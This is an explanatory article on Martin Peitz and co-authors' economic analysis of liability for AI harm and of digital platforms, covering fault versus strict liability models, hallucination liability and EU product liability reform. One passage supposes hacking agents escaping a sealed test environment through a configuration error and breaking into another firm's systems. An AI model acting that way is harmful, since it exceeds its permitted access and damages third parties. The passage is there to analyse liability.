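# Martin Peitz on the law and economics of AI liability and digital markets

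## Martin Peitz's career and the economics he works with

Martin Peitz is an economist at the University of Mannheim in Germany. He works in industrial organisation, the branch of economics that studies how firms compete and where markets fail. Much of his recent work concerns digital platforms such as app stores and online marketplaces. He and two legal scholars, Miriam Buiten of the University of St. Gallen and Alexandre de Streel of the University of Namur, wrote a 2021 policy report and a 2023 journal article on who should pay when an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm. He has also written on the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU regulation that imposes duties on designated large platforms, called gatekeepers.

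Peitz received his doctorate from Bonn in 1995 and gained tenure at the University of Alicante in Spain in 1999, according to the University of Mannheim's *Prof. Dr. Martin Peitz*. He held a chair at the International University in Germany from 2004 to 2007, according to Competition Policy International's *Martin Peitz*, and has been a professor at Mannheim since 2007. He became a director of the Mannheim Centre for Competition and Innovation in 2009 and sat on the European Commission's economic advisory group on competition policy from 2013 to 2016.

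Peitz came to liability from studying firms' incentives, and it is a small part of his output. The publications listed in the University of Mannheim's *Research* range from telephone networks and music piracy to mergers and net neutrality. Apart from some work on damages for cartel victims, the list has two journal articles on liability, both written with Buiten and de Streel.

### CERRE and its sponsors

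The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE) published the 2021 report. It is a Brussels think tank that began in 2010, according to its *From Vision to Impact*. Peitz was one of its academic directors from 2012 to 2016 and later a research fellow, a title he still held in January 2023. ProMarket's undated biography, *Martin Peitz*, lists him as a current fellow, but CERRE's biography, also titled *Martin Peitz*, listed him as a former one by November 2025. CERRE is the better authority on its own staff, so the fellowship has most likely ended.

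CERRE's members are regulators, companies and universities. CERRE (2021) reported in its October transparency policy that about 40% of its revenue came from membership fees and about 60% from project funding. By 2024, according to CERRE, fees made up 46%. A project's sponsors have seats on its steering committee and may comment on the draft. The researchers must consider every comment but may reject any of them, and sponsors and researchers communicate only through CERRE's staff.

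*EU liability rules for the age of artificial intelligence* (Buiten, de Streel and Peitz, 2021) lists two supporters, Vodafone Group and Google. In its standard statement beside the names, CERRE promises "the strictest academic independence", frees the sponsors of any responsibility for the contents and attributes the views to the authors alone, in a personal capacity. The authors also thank outside participants in their discussions, including the European consumer organisation BEUC and three Commission departments.

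Peitz's work on self-preferencing, where a platform treats its own products more favourably than rivals' products, had more backers. His chapter is part of a CERRE project that de Streel, Bourreau and colleagues (2023) published as *Effective and proportionate implementation of the DMA*, under the same statement of independence. Apple, Booking.com, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok all gave support or input, and the Commission later designated each of them, or its parent company, as a gatekeeper. DuckDuckGo and Spotify, which compete with some of those firms, also gave support or input, as did several national regulators.

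CERRE argues that sponsors with conflicting interests keep one another in check. That argument applies better to the DMA project than to the liability report, whose only named supporters were two technology companies. Google makes AI systems and would have to pay under many of the rules that the report considers. This doesn't prove that a sponsor influenced any conclusion, but it is a reason to check the reasoning closely wherever the report weighs victims' protection against innovation. CERRE began requiring its academics to declare conflicts of interest on 1 October 2021, half a year after the report appeared.

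In their 2021 textbook, *The Economics of Platforms*, Peitz and Paul Belleflamme of UCLouvain in Belgium ask, "Are we hired guns?" Peitz lists policy reports for the Commission, the German economics ministry, CERRE and GSMA, the mobile operators' association. He says he had not worked for any platform in the previous ten years and had no financial stake in one.

### Harm, care and liability

Both halves of Peitz's work start from the externality, an effect of one person's decision on other people that the person has no reason to take into account. In an example from the textbook's preface, someone who wears a mask in a pandemic lowers the risk for people nearby, who pay nothing for it. Harm to strangers is a negative externality.

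Economists who study accidents ask how such effects influence care, meaning costly effort, such as testing or supervision, that makes harm less likely or less severe. A firm has an incentive to take care when it gains from doing so. If €10,000 of extra testing would spare pedestrians €50,000 in injuries from a delivery robot, the maker has no financial reason to run the tests unless the law makes it pay for the injuries. The incentive weakens when somebody else bears the loss and cannot observe the effort, a problem called moral hazard. For example, a shop with full insurance for its cleaning robot may stop checking the robot's sensors.

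Liability law can shift a loss from the victim to the injurer, and its standards differ in what the victim must prove. Under fault-based liability, the usual standard in EU countries, the injurer pays only if the victim shows fault, damage and a causal link between them. A pedestrian run over by a delivery robot would have to prove, for example, that the owner had ignored a warning about the brakes. Under strict liability, the injurer pays whether or not it was at fault. The operator of a nuclear plant, for instance, may have to pay for a leak even if it followed every rule. The victim must still prove the damage and usually the causal link, and Buiten and colleagues point out that the law often caps the compensation or limits the kinds of damage covered. They treat the standards as a continuum. An intermediate standard presumes fault unless the injurer disproves it, so the owner of a building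 that injures a passer-by pays unless the owner can show appropriate care.

When AI causes harm, there are usually at least two parties who could have to pay for it. The producer is the firm that makes the AI system or a product containing it, such as the manufacturer of a robot vacuum cleaner. The operator is the owner or user who decides to use the system and can oversee it, such as a hospital that runs diagnostic software. The producer controls the safety features, while the operator chooses the circumstances in which the system is used.

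### Platforms and network effects

Peitz's platform research deals mostly with externalities that people welcome. A service has a network effect when its value to one user depends on what other users do. For example, a messaging app is worth more to each member as more friends join. Belleflamme and Peitz open their first chapter with the fairs of Champagne, which took off around 1180. Merchants travelled there from all over Europe because they expected to meet one another. The count of Champagne kept out dubious traders, fortified the sites and set up impartial bodies to enforce contracts. In return, he took a small share of each transaction.

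The fairs fit the book's rough definition of a platform as an entity that enables interactions between users to generate value from them. More specifically, a platform is a firm that brings users together and manages the network effects between them, as an app store does with developers and phone owners. Users find this hard to do themselves because each one who joins benefits the others without being rewarded for it. As a result, too few join, and a worthwhile exchange may never start. An intermediary can fix this by offering terms that account for the benefit each user brings to others.

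The Commission's 2015 definition of a platform required at least two groups of users. Belleflamme and Peitz (2016), in *Platforms and network effects*, object that the number of groups is partly the firm's choice. Facebook serves its members and sells their attention to advertisers. If it charged members instead, the Commission's definition would no longer cover it, even though members would interact just as before. Belleflamme and Peitz concede that no definition is right or wrong, but they prefer a broader one because it lets them apply the same mechanisms to more cases.

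Network effects can arise within a group of similar users, as on a telephone network, where each user benefits when more people join. They can also arise between different groups. On the ride-sharing service BlaBlaCar, drivers benefit from having more passengers, and passengers benefit from having more drivers. When two groups benefit each other in this way, growth in one group also helps its existing members. For example, an additional phone owner helps attract developers to an app store, and their apps benefit the other phone owners.

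The line between the two types can blur, as Belleflamme and Peitz (2019) show in *How to categorise network effects (and why)?*. Online poker players seem to be a single group of users, but in a survey that they cite, weak players made a site more attractive and strong ones made it less so. A site that tried equally hard to attract players of every skill level could fill up with experts and put everybody off. Wikipedia has readers as well as writers. When mainland China lost access to it in October 2005, contributions to the Chinese edition from writers elsewhere fell by more than 40%, even though fewer people were left to do the work. Zhang and Zhu, the economists who studied the episode, concluded that writers value an audience. Because the block was imposed from outside, it provides stronger evidence than a survey of opinions.

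### Why one side may pay nothing

In an ordinary market with constant costs, the socially best price equals the cost of serving one more customer. On a platform with network effects, the best price is below that cost because each new user also benefits everyone already there. Belleflamme and Peitz write *U*(*N*) for the value of membership when there are *N* users and *c* for the cost of serving one user. The best price is then *c* − *N* × *U*′(*N*), the cost minus the benefit that one more user brings to all the others.

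A firm in search of profit has a related motive once it serves two groups. Peitz (2023), in *Governance and Regulation of Platforms*, sets out a simple model. A member of group *a* gets the value

*v*ₐ = *r*ₐ + *α*ₐ*n*ₐ + *β*ₐ*n*_b − *A*ₐ

Here *r*ₐ is what the service is worth by itself, *n*ₐ and *n*_b are the sizes of the two groups, *α*ₐ and *β*ₐ are the strengths of the network effects within and across groups, and *A*ₐ is the fee. Group *b* has a matching equation. Peitz assumes that users' alternatives are evenly spread, so the number who join equals *v*.

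The numbers in this example are invented. A news site serves readers (group *a*) and shops (group *b*), and an extra user costs it nothing. Readers come for the news and do not care about the shops. Shops value a page on the site even if it has no readers, and value it more when there are more readers. If readers pay a fee of *A*ₐ euros and shops pay *A*_b euros, the site has *n*ₐ = 6 − *A*ₐ thousand readers and 6 + *n*ₐ − *A*_b thousand shops. For each reader fee, the table gives the shop fee that earns the site most.

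| Fee per reader (€) | Readers (thousands) | Best fee per shop (€) | Shops (thousands) | Profit (€ thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4.50 | 4.5 | 29.25 |
| 1 | 5 | 5.50 | 5.5 | 35.25 |
| 0 | 6 | 6.00 | 6.0 | 36.00 |
| −1 | 7 | 6.50 | 6.5 | 35.25 |

The site does best to let readers in free and collect everything from the shops. A €3 fee would bring in the most from readers alone (€9,000), but each euro on the fee drives away a thousand readers, and with them a thousand shops that were paying €4.50 each. If the shops' own value for a page rose from 6 to 9, the site would do best to pay each reader €1, a reader fee of −€1.

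Free access here earns the site money, and the site need not be generous or planning to ruin rivals to offer it. But free access does not make the whole price structure efficient. Peitz notes that a monopoly platform may set one group's price below the efficient level, but never both groups' prices. In the example, the shops pay €6 for something that costs the site nothing to provide.

The argument holds only if the platform can set the fee it wants and users can see what the other side pays. The first condition can fail because a negative price is often impractical or illegal. Peitz (2024), in *The Economic Theory of Two-Sided Platforms*, considers this limit highly relevant to media funded by advertising, where the audience often dislikes the advertisements and might otherwise deserve compensation. The second condition can fail in app stores. Phone owners rarely know what a store charges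 developers, so a higher charge does not put them off at once, and the store has an incentive to raise it above the level that is best for its own profit.

Low prices for one group also help a platform to get started. Nobody wants to join an empty marketplace, so if everyone expects it to stay empty, it will. The platform can solve this problem by making one group an offer so good that its members are certain to join, then charging the other group for access to them. Economists call this divide and conquer. The platform should subsidise the group whose presence the other group values more, whatever their relative sizes.

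Competition can sharpen the contrast when buyers use a single platform while sellers can join several. Each platform is then the only route to its own buyers, so it competes hard for buyers and charges sellers a monopoly price. Belleflamme and Peitz find that who gains from this arrangement depends on the model's parameter values. In some cases, despite the monopoly price, both groups do better than they would if sellers had to choose one platform. These results come from deliberately simple models, which identify the forces at work but not how large they are in any real market.

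### From hosting platforms to AI

*Rethinking Liability Rules for Online Hosting Platforms*, which Peitz published with Buiten and de Streel in 2020 after a 2019 working paper, combines his two subjects. It concerns the liability of firms that store and display what their users post or sell. Both the user and the platform can do something to prevent harm, as both the operator and the producer can with an AI system. Liability may also deter new firms, which must pay for checks and legal risk out of far smaller revenue than established ones. The AI report that the three published a year later has a separate section on barriers to entry.

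## Fault-based and strict liability for harm caused by AI

A firm has some reason to make a product safer even if no law makes it pay for injuries. As Buiten and colleagues remark, buyers may avoid a self-driving car with a reputation for running over dogs, and investors may not want to be associated with it. But they cite the tobacco industry's history as a warning against relying on such pressure. They want the law to make firms take the cost of harm to strangers into account when deciding how much care to take. Fault-based and strict liability are both meant to do this, and economists can compare how much care each produces.

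### Why both rules can lead to the same care

Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022), in *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*, compare fault-based and strict liability using a simple model. An AI system fails with probability p0, and a failure causes X euros of harm. To hold the failure probability at p0, the firm must spend C(1 − p0) on care. This cost rises at an increasing rate as the system becomes safer, so eliminating all risk is usually not worth the cost. At the socially best failure probability, p*, one more euro spent on care prevents exactly one euro of expected harm.

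Under strict liability, the firm pays X whenever the system fails, so it expects to pay p0 × X. It chooses p0 to minimise

p0 × X + C(1 − p0)

Under the authors' version of fault-based liability, the firm pays only for the risk above the best level. It minimises

(p0 − p*) × X + C(1 − p0)

The two totals differ by p* × X, which the firm cannot influence. Taking the same amount off every option does not change which is cheapest, so the firm chooses the same care under both rules. It reduces the risk until the next reduction would cost more than the harm it prevents, which happens where X = C′(1 − p0).

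A court can award damages only after a failure, so it has to convert the expected payment into an award. The paper's formula for the award is ((p0 − p*) / p0) × X, where p0 is the actual failure probability, p* is the best failure probability and X is the harm. In the paper's example, p0 is 5%, p* is 1% and X is €1 million. Four-fifths of the risk was due to the firm's fault, so the firm pays €800,000. Before the accident, the firm's expected payment is 5% of €800,000, or €40,000, which equals (5% − 1%) × €1 million.

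This differs from the textbook negligence rule, under which a firm pays for the full harm if it took less care than required and nothing otherwise. The table compares the three rules for harm of €1 million. The costs of care are invented so that 1% is the best failure probability. Each total is the cost of care plus the expected payment.

| Failure probability | Cost of care (€) | Total, strict liability (€) | Total, authors' fault rule (€) | Total, textbook negligence (€) |
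|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 50,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 |
| 3% | 8,000 | 38,000 | 28,000 | 38,000 |
| 1% | 20,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.5% | 28,000 | 33,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |

All three rules lead the firm to 1%. The textbook rule and the authors' rule have different effects if the court sets too strict a standard, such as 0.5%. Under the textbook rule, a firm that stayed at 1% would face a total cost of €30,000, so it would spend €28,000 to comply, which is more care than the extra safety is worth. Under the authors' rule, it would stay at 1%, for a total of €25,000, and the court's mistake would cost it money without changing its behaviour. Under both rules, a standard that is too lenient leads to too little care, because if the court accepts 3%, the firm stops there.

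### What separates the two regimes

The equivalence depends on a well-informed court, because applying the fault rule requires knowing how safe the system was and how safe it should have been. Buiten and colleagues doubt that courts can work this out for AI, partly because a more sophisticated system may be both more useful and less predictable, which makes the right level of care hard to state in general terms. Under strict liability, the court only has to establish the harm and its cause, and the firm, which knows its own product best, judges how safe the product should be.

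Strict liability leads a firm to take the right amount of care only if the firm expects to pay for all the harm it causes. If only 60% of victims claim, for instance because the others do not know they can, each successful claimant would have to receive about €167 for every €100 of harm.

Victims can often take precautions too. A pedestrian can stay away from a drone's landing area, but a rule that compensates every injury in full weakens the financial reason to do so. Economists call this double moral hazard, because both sides influence the risk and no simple payment makes both bear the full loss. People have strong reasons to avoid injury regardless of compensation, so the problem is probably more serious for property damage than for personal injury.

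The regimes also affect how much of a risky activity takes place. In the table, a firm that takes the best care still causes expected harm of €10,000. It pays for this harm under strict liability but not under either fault rule. Suppose the system earns the firm €25,000 before these costs. Under a fault rule, the firm makes €5,000 after paying for care and goes ahead, although care and harm together cost society €30,000. Under strict liability, it would lose €5,000, so it does not go ahead. Buiten and colleagues use this argument to explain why most jurisdictions impose strict liability for driving a car, which remains dangerous even when drivers are careful.

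The same mechanism can stop useful activities. If the system also spares other people €12,000 of harm, perhaps because it replaces a more dangerous machine, society gains €7,000 from its use. But the firm earns nothing from preventing that harm, so it still stays out. This is the authors' main reservation about strict liability, and why they say that a move to it strengthens the case for public support of innovation.

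In their view, liability can encourage new technology as well as slow it. A firm that must pay for accidents has a reason to invent safer designs, and customers may adopt its product sooner if they know this. The firm can also pass part of its expected payments on to customers through higher prices. Liability is a greater problem for start-ups, because one large claim can bankrupt them and investors may refuse to fund them. Compulsory insurance would help, but an insured firm has less reason to be careful.

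### Rare failures that hit many people

How much a court can learn about a firm's care depends on the type of risk. If 100,000 robot vacuum cleaners each have a 1% chance of causing an accident in a year, there will be about 1,000 accidents, and if the chance is 5%, there will be about 5,000. A court can infer from the total how safe the product is, even though no household can predict its own accident. A fault rule can therefore work well for this type of risk, and Buiten and colleagues suggest that the firm could pay into a pool when accidents exceed the optimal number.

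Other failures are rare and affect everyone at once. The authors' example is an AI system that should detect attacks on a store of personal data and misses one. A system with a 1% yearly chance of such a failure has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. With a 5% yearly chance of failure, it still has about a 60% chance. A court can therefore infer little about which system it is dealing with from ten years without a failure, or from a single breach. The authors call this a high-risk environment and prefer strict liability for it on practical grounds, because the court can award €1 million without estimating any probability. They write that many cases of AI risk are of this type but offer no data on how many.

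Buiten and colleagues acknowledge that strict liability has a weakness in this environment. A firm that faces a rare, enormous claim may leave the market when the claim arrives. If the firm in the table has only €200,000 to lose, doing nothing costs it an expected €10,000, while reducing the risk to 3% would cost it €14,000 in care and expected payments, so it takes no care.

The authors therefore want safety certification alongside liability for some sensitive uses, such as health. They oppose exempting certified firms from liability, since a firm knows more than the certifier and would then have a reason to hide problems. Certification is also more likely than liability to keep small firms out of the market, because its cost is largely fixed, whereas expected damages grow with sales.

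### When two parties can take care

An accident often depends on several parties. Economists of law generally advise placing liability on the least-cost avoider, the party that can reduce the harm most cheaply. Buiten and colleagues test this advice in two extreme cases.

In one of them, care by either party is enough, so each party's care is a substitute for the other's. Suppose that a warehouse robot has a 5% chance of causing €1 million of harm. The risk falls to 1% if the producer improves its obstacle detection for €30,000 or if the operator builds a fence for €22,000. (The costs are again invented.) Either measure prevents €40,000 of expected harm, so the fence is worth building. But if the law splits damages equally, the fence reduces the operator's expected payment only from €25,000 to €5,000. The operator will not spend €22,000 to save €20,000, and the producer will not spend €30,000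 to save the same amount.

If the operator alone is liable, it builds the fence. If the producer alone is liable, it can pay the operator between €22,000 and €30,000 to build it, and both gain. The law therefore does not always need to identify which party can prevent the harm at lower cost. But this arrangement works only if the two can bargain at little cost and the producer can check that the fence is there.

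In the opposite case, the risk falls only if both parties take care, so their efforts are complements. The authors cite the Boeing 737 Max, which crashed in 2018 and 2019 after a faulty sensor reading triggered software meant to prevent a stall. They argue that such a system is only as safe as its weakest part, although in hindsight a reliable sensor or more robust software might each seem sufficient. They expect complements to be common in high-risk environments. A self-driving car, for example, needs both working sensors and working software.

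In their numerical example, a lapse by either party raises the probability of an accident from 3% to 5%. With harm of €1 million, the lapse adds €20,000 of expected harm. Splitting liability equally again gives each party too little incentive, because taking care saves it only €10,000. If care costs the sensor maker €12,000 and the software maker €6,000, both should take care, but the sensor maker won't. Even when care costs each party less than €10,000, a party won't take care if it doubts that the other will, because its care alone doesn't reduce the risk.

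Making each party pay the full €1 million would restore the incentive, but the victim would collect €2 million. The authors propose charging each party only for the additional risk, which comes to ((5% − 3%) / 5%) × €1 million, or €400,000. The victim then receives €800,000, which is less than the harm. Each careless party's expected payment is 5% × €400,000, or the full €20,000.

The calculation assumes that the court can tell that the failure probability was 5% and not 3%. If it cannot, and awards €400,000 against each party after every accident, taking care lowers a party's expected payment from €20,000 to €12,000. This €8,000 saving is a weaker incentive than the equal split provided. Buiten and colleagues concede that courts lack this information, and their argument about rare failures explains why. They conclude that when nobody can prove who took care, even strict liability produces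 too little care unless damages exceed the harm. Where the parties can document their efforts, a court could instead place full liability on whichever party has no proof.

### Who should pay for hallucinations

The bargain over the fence fails if the liable party cannot observe what it is paying for. This problem is central to *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026), a theoretical paper that began as a Barcelona working paper in 2025. Hallucinations are false outputs that are confident and plausible. The paper compares liability for the developer, whom Buiten and colleagues call the producer, with liability for the operator.

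The operator is an expert, such as a doctor who must choose between an established medication and surgery. The risky option benefits the expert but may cause the patient a larger harm and damage the expert's reputation. An AI tool recommends one of the options. The tool draws on exact information with some probability, and its advice is then right. Otherwise it hallucinates, and its advice is no better than a coin toss. The expert can spend resources to check the advice, which sometimes exposes a hallucination. The developer can invest in making the tool more accurate than the publicly known baseline, but the expert cannot observe whether it has done so.

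If the expert is liable, the expert bears all the harm and therefore checks exactly when checking is worthwhile. However, the developer invests nothing in accuracy, because customers will not pay more for accuracy they cannot see and the developer owes nothing to patients. If the developer is liable, it does invest, though less than would be best. The expert may then follow a favourable recommendation without checking, since the developer will pay for any harm. An expert with a reputation to lose may instead avoid the risky option too often, knowing that checking will no longer seem worthwhile and fearing the consequences of unchecked advice.

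The better liability rule depends on how good the technology already is. De Chiara and colleagues illustrate this with one set of values, for which their formulas give several thresholds. Below a baseline accuracy of about 14%, a liable expert does not use the tool for risky decisions. From there to about 65%, operator liability is better because it gets the expert to check. Above 65%, developer liability is better because the gain in accuracy outweighs the loss of checking. Above about 89%, even a liable expert would stop checking. The percentages depend on invented inputs, but the order is general. Operator liability can be the better rule only while human checking matters, and liability should move to the developer as the technology matures. For activities that are worth doing even without advice, developer liability is always better in the model.

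A compromise would make the developer liable only if the expert had checked. This gives both a reason to act, but the expert may check merely to avoid liability. A court must also be able to verify that the check took place. The model assumes a single developer and parties rich enough to pay for any harm. If customers could observe accuracy, operator liability alone would achieve the best outcome. Independent testing of AI tools could therefore change which liability rule is best as much as better technology does.

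### Is AI safer than what it replaces?

The worry that strict liability suppresses useful AI rests on the premise that AI is safer than what it replaces. Buiten and colleagues expect AI to be "generally safer than non-AI counterparts". If they are right, keeping a system off the market leaves a more dangerous alternative in use. They give examples such as self-driving cars and diagnostic tools, but add that a system that assists a human is safer only if the human supervises it properly.

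They did not apply their model to autonomous software agents, which are a difficult case for the premise. Suppose a company tests the hacking skills of several hundred agents in an environment that should be sealed. A configuration error connects them to the internet, and many break into another firm's computers.

A self-driving car replaces a human driver, whose accidents provide a baseline, but the test in this invented case replaces no comparable human activity. There is therefore little avoided harm to set against the damage. If the agents are copies of one model, they share the same flaws, so their failures are correlated. On the paper's reasoning, both features favour strict liability. Whether agents are more or less dangerous on average than the people whose work they take over is a separate question, and answering it would require accident rates for the same tasks.

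### Harm without a price

Every formula above contains X, the harm in euros. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt questioned this kind of calculation in a 2021 keynote lecture. The slides are *AI Liability and the Ideologies of Traditional Law and Economics* (2021), from COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computation. She was criticizing law and economics in general rather than Buiten and colleagues' work.

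The lecture concerns fundamental rights such as privacy, non-discrimination and the presumption of innocence. Hildebrandt argues that violations of these rights may be foreseeable but are often not measurable. When analysts put a number on them anyway, it becomes natural to subtract that number from the gains of innovation and overlook that one group gains while another loses. Identifying the least-cost avoider raises the same difficulty, because someone must first decide whether "cost" means a firm's missed profits or a person's lost rights.

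Hildebrandt also draws on the policy researcher Andy Stirling's distinction between situations where outcomes and their probabilities are known and those where they are not. A cost-benefit analysis needs both, and they may be known for accidents with self-driving cars but unknown for a city full of connected sensors. Hildebrandt therefore favours a precautionary approach, in which developers judge in words how likely a violation is and act to prevent it before anyone has calculated its cost.

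The objection applies to both regimes, unlike the problem of courts' information. Under strict liability, the court doesn't have to estimate p0 and p*, but it still has to estimate X. If a court values harm of €1 million at only €500,000, the firm in the table minimises its costs at a failure probability of 3% instead of 1%, and switching to fault-based liability would not correct that error.

Buiten and colleagues concede that society has to assign monetary values to harm to life and health, that money may never fully compensate for a physical injury, and that their method is hard to apply to "unknown unknowns", events whose probability nobody can estimate. They accept that society may ban AI from some activities on ethical grounds, or hold it to a higher standard than humans, and then weigh costs and benefits within those limits. Their model therefore works best for crashes and damaged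 goods, where courts have long experience setting compensation, and worst for discrimination or surveillance.

The two sides are closer on strict liability than their methods suggest. Hildebrandt calls it "crucial" to consider strict liability for damage caused by autonomous AI. But COHUBICOL's slides also propose letting individuals and non-governmental organisations ask a court to stop a harmful practice, a remedy that does not require an estimate of X.

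## What EU liability law should say about AI

Most EU countries make the victim of an accident prove fault, damage and a causal link between them. In their 2021 report, Buiten and colleagues ask where AI makes this too difficult and find gaps in establishing fault, proving causation and dividing responsibility between the producer and the operator.

Fault means failing to act as a reasonable person would. If nobody could have anticipated what an AI system did, the victim has to show that the operator maintained or supervised it badly. In some countries it is unclear whether just using the system could count as negligent. Negligence is especially hard to judge when software advises people. C-Path, a program for detecting cancer, found indicators of breast cancer that contradicted the prevailing medical view. Doctors cannot easily check such advice against their training, so it is hard to say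 when following it would be careless.

Causation is difficult to prove because the harm may stem from the original program, its later training, a sensor, another firm's data or how the owner used the machine. Many scholars and officials want the law to require more transparency, but Buiten and colleagues expect this to be of limited help. Courts already rely on experts to decide cases about medicines that patients do not understand. Explaining an advanced system's output is costly and may make the system less accurate. Liability rules therefore have to work for opaque systems too.

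A 2019 house fire in the United States combined all these problems. A robot vacuum cleaner clung to a floor heater and caught fire. Perhaps the machine was defective because it did not avoid the heater, or perhaps the owner was careless to run it while the heater was on. If the owner was careless, running it near a wall radiator might be careless too.

### Software, updates and learning

Buiten and colleagues begin with the producer, because autonomy moves control from the operator to the firm that designs the system. Since 1985, the Product Liability Directive has made producers liable for damage caused by defective products, without proof of fault. The victim must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. Buiten and colleagues want to update these terms while keeping the directive's balance between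 victims and producers.

The 1985 directive covers movable goods, which lawyers generally take to mean tangible ones. Software on a DVD counts as a product, but the same program may not count if the customer downloads it, and countries have differed on this. The authors see no good reason for the distinction. An insulin app that miscalculates a dose is equally dangerous however the patient obtained it, so they would cover all software.

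This would create a new need to distinguish products from services. Service providers are usually liable only if they were at fault, partly because a customer can show a provider's carelessness more easily than a hidden flaw in a product. But people who once bought CDs now subscribe to Spotify, and more AI systems may soon run as services in the cloud. Buiten and colleagues expect the law will eventually need either one regime for both or much clearer definitions.

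Software also changes after the sale. Liability under the 1985 directive depends on whether the defect existed when the product entered circulation. This rule assumes that the producer loses control of the product at that point, but a firm that sends out updates still has control. The authors therefore suggest making producers liable if they fail to provide safety updates, for a period the law would have to define. A user's failure to install an update should count against the user.

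For systems that keep learning, regulators could require the producer to test the system and "freeze" it before sale. This would make harm easier to predict, but users would lose any improvements from further learning.

### When an autonomous product is defective

Buiten and colleagues reject a rule that would treat any harm by a fully autonomous product as proof of a defect, even though the producer designs the learning process, decides when the product is safe enough to sell and earns the profit. They expect that producers would respond by no longer calling their products fully autonomous and by writing longer manuals. Producers would also bear all of the harm from AI without receiving all of its benefits, and operators would have too little reason to be careful.

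Another possibility is to keep strict liability for manufacturing defects and merely presume fault for defects in design and instructions. But most AI defects are design defects, so victims of AI would have less protection than victims of ordinary machines.

The authors prefer to accept that a sound system sometimes causes harm and ask how often it may do so. The court would look at the error rate of the whole fleet running the same algorithm. Comparing one decision with what a careful person would have done can mislead, because AI makes different mistakes from people. A self-driving car may miss a white truck in bright surroundings, which a human driver would easily have seen, and still crash less often than human drivers.

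Suppose that a producer sells 200,000 robot vacuum cleaners and 10 of them start a fire. (The numbers are invented.) If the law allows one fire per 50,000 machines, the limit is 4 fires, so the fleet is defective and all 10 victims can claim. If only 4 machines had started fires, no victim could claim. Near the limit, a small difference in safety determines whether the producer pays for all the harm or none of it, as under the textbook negligence rule.

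The test also requires a court to know both the actual and the acceptable failure rate, and the authors doubt that courts have this information. It therefore suits household products sold in large numbers better than systems that fail once in a decade. Buiten and colleagues note in their 2022 working paper that some lawyers already regard the 1985 regime as, in effect, fault-based liability. A failure-rate test would bring the regime closer to that.

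The legal scholar Gerhard Wagner, whom they cite, warns that if courts compare fleets with one another, they may find every algorithm except the safest defective, which could harm competition.

In a later draft written alone, *Product Liability for Defective AI* (2023), Miriam Buiten keeps the acceptable failure rate but adds different standards for different types of defect and a risk-utility test for design. Under this test, a design is defective if another design would have prevented more harm than it cost. If a €4 sensor in each of the 200,000 machines would have prevented 6 fires that did €150,000 of damage each, the producer would have spent €800,000 to avoid €900,000 of harm. The design without the sensor is therefore defective, but it would not be if the sensor cost €5. The cost of safety then determines the acceptable failure rate, although the court still needs the cost and damage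 figures.

The published version, *Product liability for defective AI* (Buiten, 2024), ties the standard to how much the producer and the user each control and know about the risk. A fire risk that only the producer could have discovered suggests a defect, while a risk that the user knew about and could easily have avoided counts against finding one.

### Who has to prove what

Victims also need evidence. An AI tool may give a wrong diagnosis without visibly malfunctioning, and the cost of experts may deter people from suing. Some scholars would reverse the burden of proof, so that producers must show their product was sound. Buiten and colleagues think this would shift too much risk to producers, which include Google, one of the report's sponsors. They also point out that AI systems can keep logs, which may give victims better evidence than older machines did.

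They would lower the standard of proof instead. The law could support this with duties to disclose evidence and record data, and with rules that shift the cost of experts.

The difference matters most when the evidence is gone. If the fire destroys the vacuum cleaner and its logs, a producer who bears the burden of proof loses. Under a lower standard of proof, the victim still needs something that points to a defect, such as reports of similar fires. In 2021, the authors made one exception, for medical AI, where they wrote that reversing the burden for fault or causation "would be prudent". Their 2022 paper omits this passage.

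### Why operators should also be liable

Liability gives operators a reason to supervise AI systems that need supervision, and to update and properly use those that don't. Buiten and colleagues also find it appropriate for operators to bear some of a system's cost, since they benefit from it.

Li, Faure and Havu (2022), in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, also examine liability through law and economics. They expect that AI will not be fully autonomous for the foreseeable future, so they conclude that incentives for the people involved remain important. This supports keeping operators liable.

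How much the operator must do should depend on what the producer promises. If the producer promises that a product works alone, the operator only has to use and maintain it properly. If the instructions call for supervision, an operator who ignores them is probably negligent. The manual for the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, includes an instruction to supervise small children and pets while it runs. But Buiten and colleagues add that advertising matters too, because buyers of a robot advertised as saving time can reasonably expect not to have to watch it.

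Drivers face a harder version of this problem. In 2018, a Tesla driver died in a crash while playing a video game instead of monitoring the car. *AI liability in Europe* (Botero Arcila, 2024) examines how well the EU's liability proposals deal with such interactions between people and AI. Liability gives a driver a reason to pay attention, but it cannot make hours of passive monitoring easier. A court could reasonably treat a design as defective if it relies on drivers to keep watching when the producer can foresee that they will stop. Otherwise, the duty to supervise would let the producer pass the cost of a poor design to its customers.

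To make the division of duties clearer, the authors propose "autonomy labels", modelled on the EU's energy labels. A label would tell buyers how much supervision a product needs, and courts could use it to divide liability. Few people read long lists of warnings, so a short label could work better. But the authors warn that if a higher grade brings more liability, producers may prefer semi-autonomous products even where full autonomy would be safer. A single grade would also be hard to assign to a car that can drive itself on a motorway but not in a town.

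### Strict liability sector by sector

In October 2020, the European Parliament proposed strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems listed in an annex. Operators of other AI systems would have faced fault-based liability, with fault presumed. Buiten and colleagues would consider strict operator liability only for particular sectors or applications.

They object to a general list mainly because risk depends on context. The same image-recognition software might sort parcels or steer a car. Litigants would argue over whether a device counts as AI and as high-risk, and lawmakers would have to keep revising the list (the Parliament suggested at least every six months). Strict liability for AI would also depart sharply from the law of several countries. France holds the keeper of any object strictly liable for the harm it does, while Germany relies mainly on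 fault. The authors see some value in these differences, because countries can learn from one another's experience with a new technology.

They considered whether operators should be liable for AI as owners are for animals or parents for children, who are also hard to control. But they argue that strict liability is normally justified by an unusual danger, whereas they expect AI to be safer than what it replaces. They concede that strict liability compensates victims even when no amount of supervision would have prevented the harm, saves the cost of arguing about fault and is more predictable.

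Their approach works well for self-driving cars. EU law already distinguishes cars that may still need the driver to intervene from fully automated ones. It also requires event data recorders and insurance, which in 2021 had to cover at least €1 million per injured victim or €5 million per claim. An injured pedestrian can therefore usually collect from an insurer while the companies argue about the software. People harmed by a robot vacuum cleaner have no comparable protection. If one starts a fire that damages a neighbour's flat, the neighbour must prove a defect or the owner's fault to be compensated.

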